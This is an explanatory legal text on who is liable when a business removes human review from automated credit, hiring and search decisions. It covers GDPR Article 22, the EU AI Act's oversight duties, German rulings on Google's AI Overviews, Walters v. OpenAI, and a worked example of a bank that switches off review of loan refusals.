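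### When the client may not remove the reviewer

A contract clause accepting the risk of full automation does not make the automation lawful. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

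The right in Article 22 has three exceptions. A business can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

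The court was concerned that the lender dealt with the applicant but didn't know how the score worked, while the agency knew but claimed to have decided nothing. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

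Under the SCHUFA ruling, a supplier that scores people for a client may have made the decision in law if the client "draws strongly" on the score, even if their contract describes the score as a recommendation and the client as the decision-maker. The court didn't say how often a client must follow the score to meet that test. A lender that follows it in 99% of cases probably does, but 70% is less clear.

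In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would let a business treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make the contract exception easier to use but keep the right to human intervention.

The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets businesses automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply when an employee approves everything without looking.

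### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It divides the work between the supplier (the "provider") and the client (the "deployer").

| | Supplier (provider) | Client (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people to oversee it |
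| What this involves | Reviewers can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override it and stop it | Reviewers have the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| How it can fail | The system gives no usable way to question a result | Nobody oversees the system, or reviewers have no authority |

For uses such as credit and hiring, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the same law moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A client that removes its reviewers before the relevant date won't breach these duties, but it still has to comply with the GDPR.

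The Act requires the supplier to provide oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. A lender could argue that two trained employees provide this oversight if they watch the overall results and can stop the system. No court has decided whether this is enough when the system refuses thousands of people a day and nobody reads their applications.

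Once the duties apply, a business that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The supplier and client can't exchange their duties by contract. But a client can legally become the provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on it.

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bans California employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone. He had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025. An employer that has promised to cover its software supplier's losses is still bound by the ban. How much the law protects workers will depend on what counts as a human decision, since a manager could approve a list of 200 dismissals in a minute while barely considering any of them.

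### Warnings to check the output

Suppliers often warn users that AI can make mistakes and advise them to verify its answers. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on a similar argument from Google. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court issued an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the claims while the dispute continues. PPC Land describes it as the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory content in AI Overviews.

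German law generally treats a search engine as a go-between for other people's pages, so it is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply to Google's overviews. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court reasoned that an overview combines its sources into a new text, with claims that appear in none of them. Google controls the system and is responsible for the result. The court also thought that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without the overviews.

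The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results. It is less clear whether the court considered an actual warning, because Vetrugno writes that the overview carried no visible warning of unreliability, while ASIS International reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a company isn't protected in such a case just because users could check the results, but weaker evidence that a prominent warning wouldn't protect it.

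The publishers had a particularly strong answer to Google's argument, because a user's failure to check would harm the publishers, not the user. A rejected loan applicant is in the same position. A warning on the lender's screen that scores may be wrong helps the applicant only if an employee acts on it, so it can't help when no employee is looking at the screen.

In June, Google was set to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Vetrugno says courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions about AI-generated statements under different German laws, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case. He considers this a convergence, though it is still early. The cases concern false statements to the public, not liability for unreviewed decisions about customers.

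An American court gave warnings more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim. The warning mattered because a person could doubt the claim before it caused any harm. No one would have had that chance if a system had automatically refused the host a loan because of the same claim.

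### A lender that switches off review

Suppose a bank in Germany buys loan-scoring software from a supplier in London, on the supplier's standard terms and under English law. The contract contains the exclusion and indemnity for full automation. The bank's employees have been reviewing every refusal, but in January 2027 a manager switches off the review to save money. The system then confuses an applicant, Nadia, with someone who has unpaid debts, and refuses her a €12,000 loan. She borrows the money elsewhere for a year at 11% instead of 7%, which costs her an extra

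€12,000 × (0.11 − 0.07) = €480.

The bank has to answer to Nadia first. She can ask it to explain the decision and have a person reconsider it. The GDPR gives her these rights, and so does a new EU directive on consumer credit, which covers most loans up to €100,000 and which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR if she shows that the bank violated it and that this caused her loss. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help her because her loss is purely financial.

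The supplier may also be liable to Nadia, depending on its role. If it calculates the scores from its own database and the bank relies strongly on them, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the supplier has made an automated decision too. Under the GDPR, each business responsible for the same damage can be liable to her for all of it and then seek a contribution from the other. If the supplier only processes data on the bank's instructions, its liability is much narrower. In either case, the supplier cannot use the exclusion in its contract with the bank against her.

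The regulator would also start with the bank. Under the GDPR, it can fine a bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for automating refusals without a valid exception or ignoring requests for human intervention. The bank can't defend itself by citing the supplier's contract, since the bank chose to use the system this way. If human review is still switched off after December 2, 2027, the bank may also breach the AI Act by having nobody oversee the system. The supplier would be in breach if it had designed software that nobody could effectively oversee. The Act applies to the supplier even though it is in London, because the bank uses the system in the EU.

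Only the dispute between the bank and the supplier depends mainly on the clause. The 1977 Act should apply, because the supplier is based in London and English law would therefore probably govern the contract even if the parties hadn't chosen it. If the bank claims its losses from the supplier, the supplier will have to show that the exclusion was reasonable. It has a good argument if it told the bank how often the software confuses people with similar names and required a reviewer for that reason, but a poor one if it knew about the problem and said nothing. If Nadia recovers her €480 from the supplier, the indemnity should let the supplier claim the money from the bank, unless the supplier's own breach of contract brings the case within an exception.

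The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require an American lender to give Nadia specific reasons for the refusal. The rulings in Mobley's case concern employment, so she could not simply rely on them in a dispute over a loan. But federal credit rules count a business that regularly participates in credit decisions as a creditor, and she might argue that this includes the supplier of the score.

Some of these rules are well established, while others have yet to be tested in court:

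| Jurisdiction | Settled | Untried or still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies strongly on it | How much reliance is enough, and whether monitoring overall results satisfies the AI Act |
| Germany | A company can be directly liable for what its AI publishes, according to several lower courts | Whether the Federal Court of Justice will agree, and whether a prominent warning changes the result |
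| England and Wales | A supplier can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence | Whether an exclusion triggered by unreviewed use is reasonable |
| United States | An employer can't avoid discrimination law by delegating its hiring | Whether Workday acted as employers' agent, and whether a supplier can recover such losses from its clients |
| British Columbia | One tribunal has held an airline responsible for its chatbot's answer, without binding other courts | Whether a clear term in the customer's contract would have protected the airline |

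The bank could avoid much of this by removing human review only for loans the system approves in full. An applicant who gets the loan she asked for has little reason to contest the decision. A wrong approval can still harm her if she can't afford the repayments, so before removing the reviewer, the bank would need to measure how often the system makes that mistake.
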